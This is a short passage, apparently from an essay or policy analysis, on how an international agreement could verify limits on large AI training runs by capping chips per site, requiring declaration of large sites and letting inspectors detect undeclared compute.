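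Limits on large-scale training are the easiest for outsiders to verify, though verifying them would still be hard. Anthropic noted in its June report that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". But a run that needs 100,000 chips for a month also needs a very large building, a lot of power and hardware from a small number of manufacturers. An agreement could cap the number of chips at each site and require owners to declare large sites, with no exception for defensive projects. An inspector who found 100,000 undeclared chips could then identify a violation without knowing what they were for.
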